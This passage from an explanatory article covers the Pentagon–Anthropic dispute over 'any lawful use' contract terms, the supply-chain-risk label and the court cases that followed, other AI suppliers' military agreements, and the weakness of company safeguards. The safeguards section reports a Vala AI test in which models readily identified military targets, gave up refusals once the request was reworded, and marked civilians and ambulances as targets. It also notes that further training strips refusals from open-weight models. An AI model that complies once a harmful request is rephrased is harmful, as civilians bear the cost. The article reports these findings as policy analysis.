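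Shoker and Dorsey report that companies do not use international law or military decision support as criteria for deciding whether a model is safe to sell. Laws on AI safety tend to follow the companies' lists of risks. An Illinois bill, for example, would require developers to assess "catastrophic risks", a term that has usually covered dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, not targeting mistakes.

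### The dispute over "any lawful use"

Companies can set stricter limits than the law does. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include the words "any lawful use" in its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court's account. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused.

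The Pentagon argues that elected governments and their armed forces should make military decisions, and that a supplier shouldn't be able to block a lawful mission. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that companies shouldn't interfere in particular operations but thinks they may refuse whole categories of use. His position gives an unelected company a say in how the military operates, and commanders can't rely on a tool that may not carry out a request. But if lawfulness is the only limit, as the Pentagon wants, the department that wants to use the model also decides, often in secret, whether the use is lawful.

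Anthropic's two prohibitions, on autonomous weapons and on surveillance of Americans, would not have barred a system that proposes foreign suspects for a human to approve. The dispute therefore had little to do with ranking people from intelligence files. Both prohibitions were in force while Maven's users had access to Claude during the war on Iran.

After the refusal, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In early March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for products that could expose the government to dangers such as spying or sabotage. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and gave its staff up to 180 days to remove Claude.

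Anthropic challenged the label in two courts. In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one, finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in continued use of Claude. Neomi Rao, one of the judges in the majority, called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The same concern applies to all language models, including those the Pentagon bought instead of Claude.

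Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has overturned similar rulings before. The second case, in San Francisco, concerns a parallel designation under a different law. The judge there found the government's evidence less convincing, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the record behind the government's actions as "slim". Both cases are about which suppliers the Pentagon may exclude, so neither will decide how it may use AI in targeting.

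### The other suppliers

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with other companies to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The companies are SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The department says having several suppliers prevents it from becoming dependent on one. Having several also weakens each company's bargaining position, because the department can more easily replace a supplier that objects to a use.

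Google's contract limits how its models may be used but gives the company little power to enforce those limits. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the contract allows "any lawful government purpose" but says the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision. Google can't veto lawful government decisions, and it may never find out if someone breaks these limits on a classified network. Like Anthropic's terms, the reported wording doesn't prevent staff from using a model to propose targets for human approval.

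### Why company safeguards are weak

Besides using contracts, companies train models to refuse harmful requests, use other software to block such requests, and close the accounts of people who break the rules. In November 2026, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, published *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*, which tested the refusal training and the blocking software. Vals AI mainly asked current models to find people and targets in drone and satellite images. Most of the drone scenes were artificial.

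*AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about half the models complied immediately. Refusals were uncommon, and describing the task differently usually overcame them. No blocking software stopped a request. The models often marked civilians, ambulances and soldiers who had surrendered or could no longer fight as targets, and many marked the school in real satellite images of Minab.

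The Vals AI results are strong evidence that a user can't depend on a model to refuse an unlawful request. They are weaker evidence about how often a military system would get targets wrong, because Vals AI did not specifically evaluate accuracy, compliance with the law of armed conflict or performance in real military work. Results on images also don't show how a model would treat a folder of interrogation reports. Refusals would probably be even less useful there, because a request to summarise what the files contain about Khalid looks the same whether the reader intends to prosecute, recruit or kill him.

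None of these safeguards reliably restricts someone who runs an open-weight model. The model runs on the user's own computers, so the developer can't see or block requests or close an account. Users can weaken the model's refusals with further training, and the developer can't recall copies or force users to install a safer version.

A licence may forbid military use, but the developer has to discover the violation and find a court that will enforce the licence. Meta's terms prohibited military use when Chinese researchers adapted Llama to make ChatBIT, a military model, and Meta could only say that it had not authorised this. Meta later allowed American national security agencies to use its models. Drinkall lists Defense Llama, a version that Scale AI adapted for military planning and analysis of adversaries.

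Customers can also switch to an open-weight model if a company refuses to serve them, as some surveillance users did when Anthropic blocked them. A user who runs such a model on a private network is limited only by the law and by others' willingness to enforce it.
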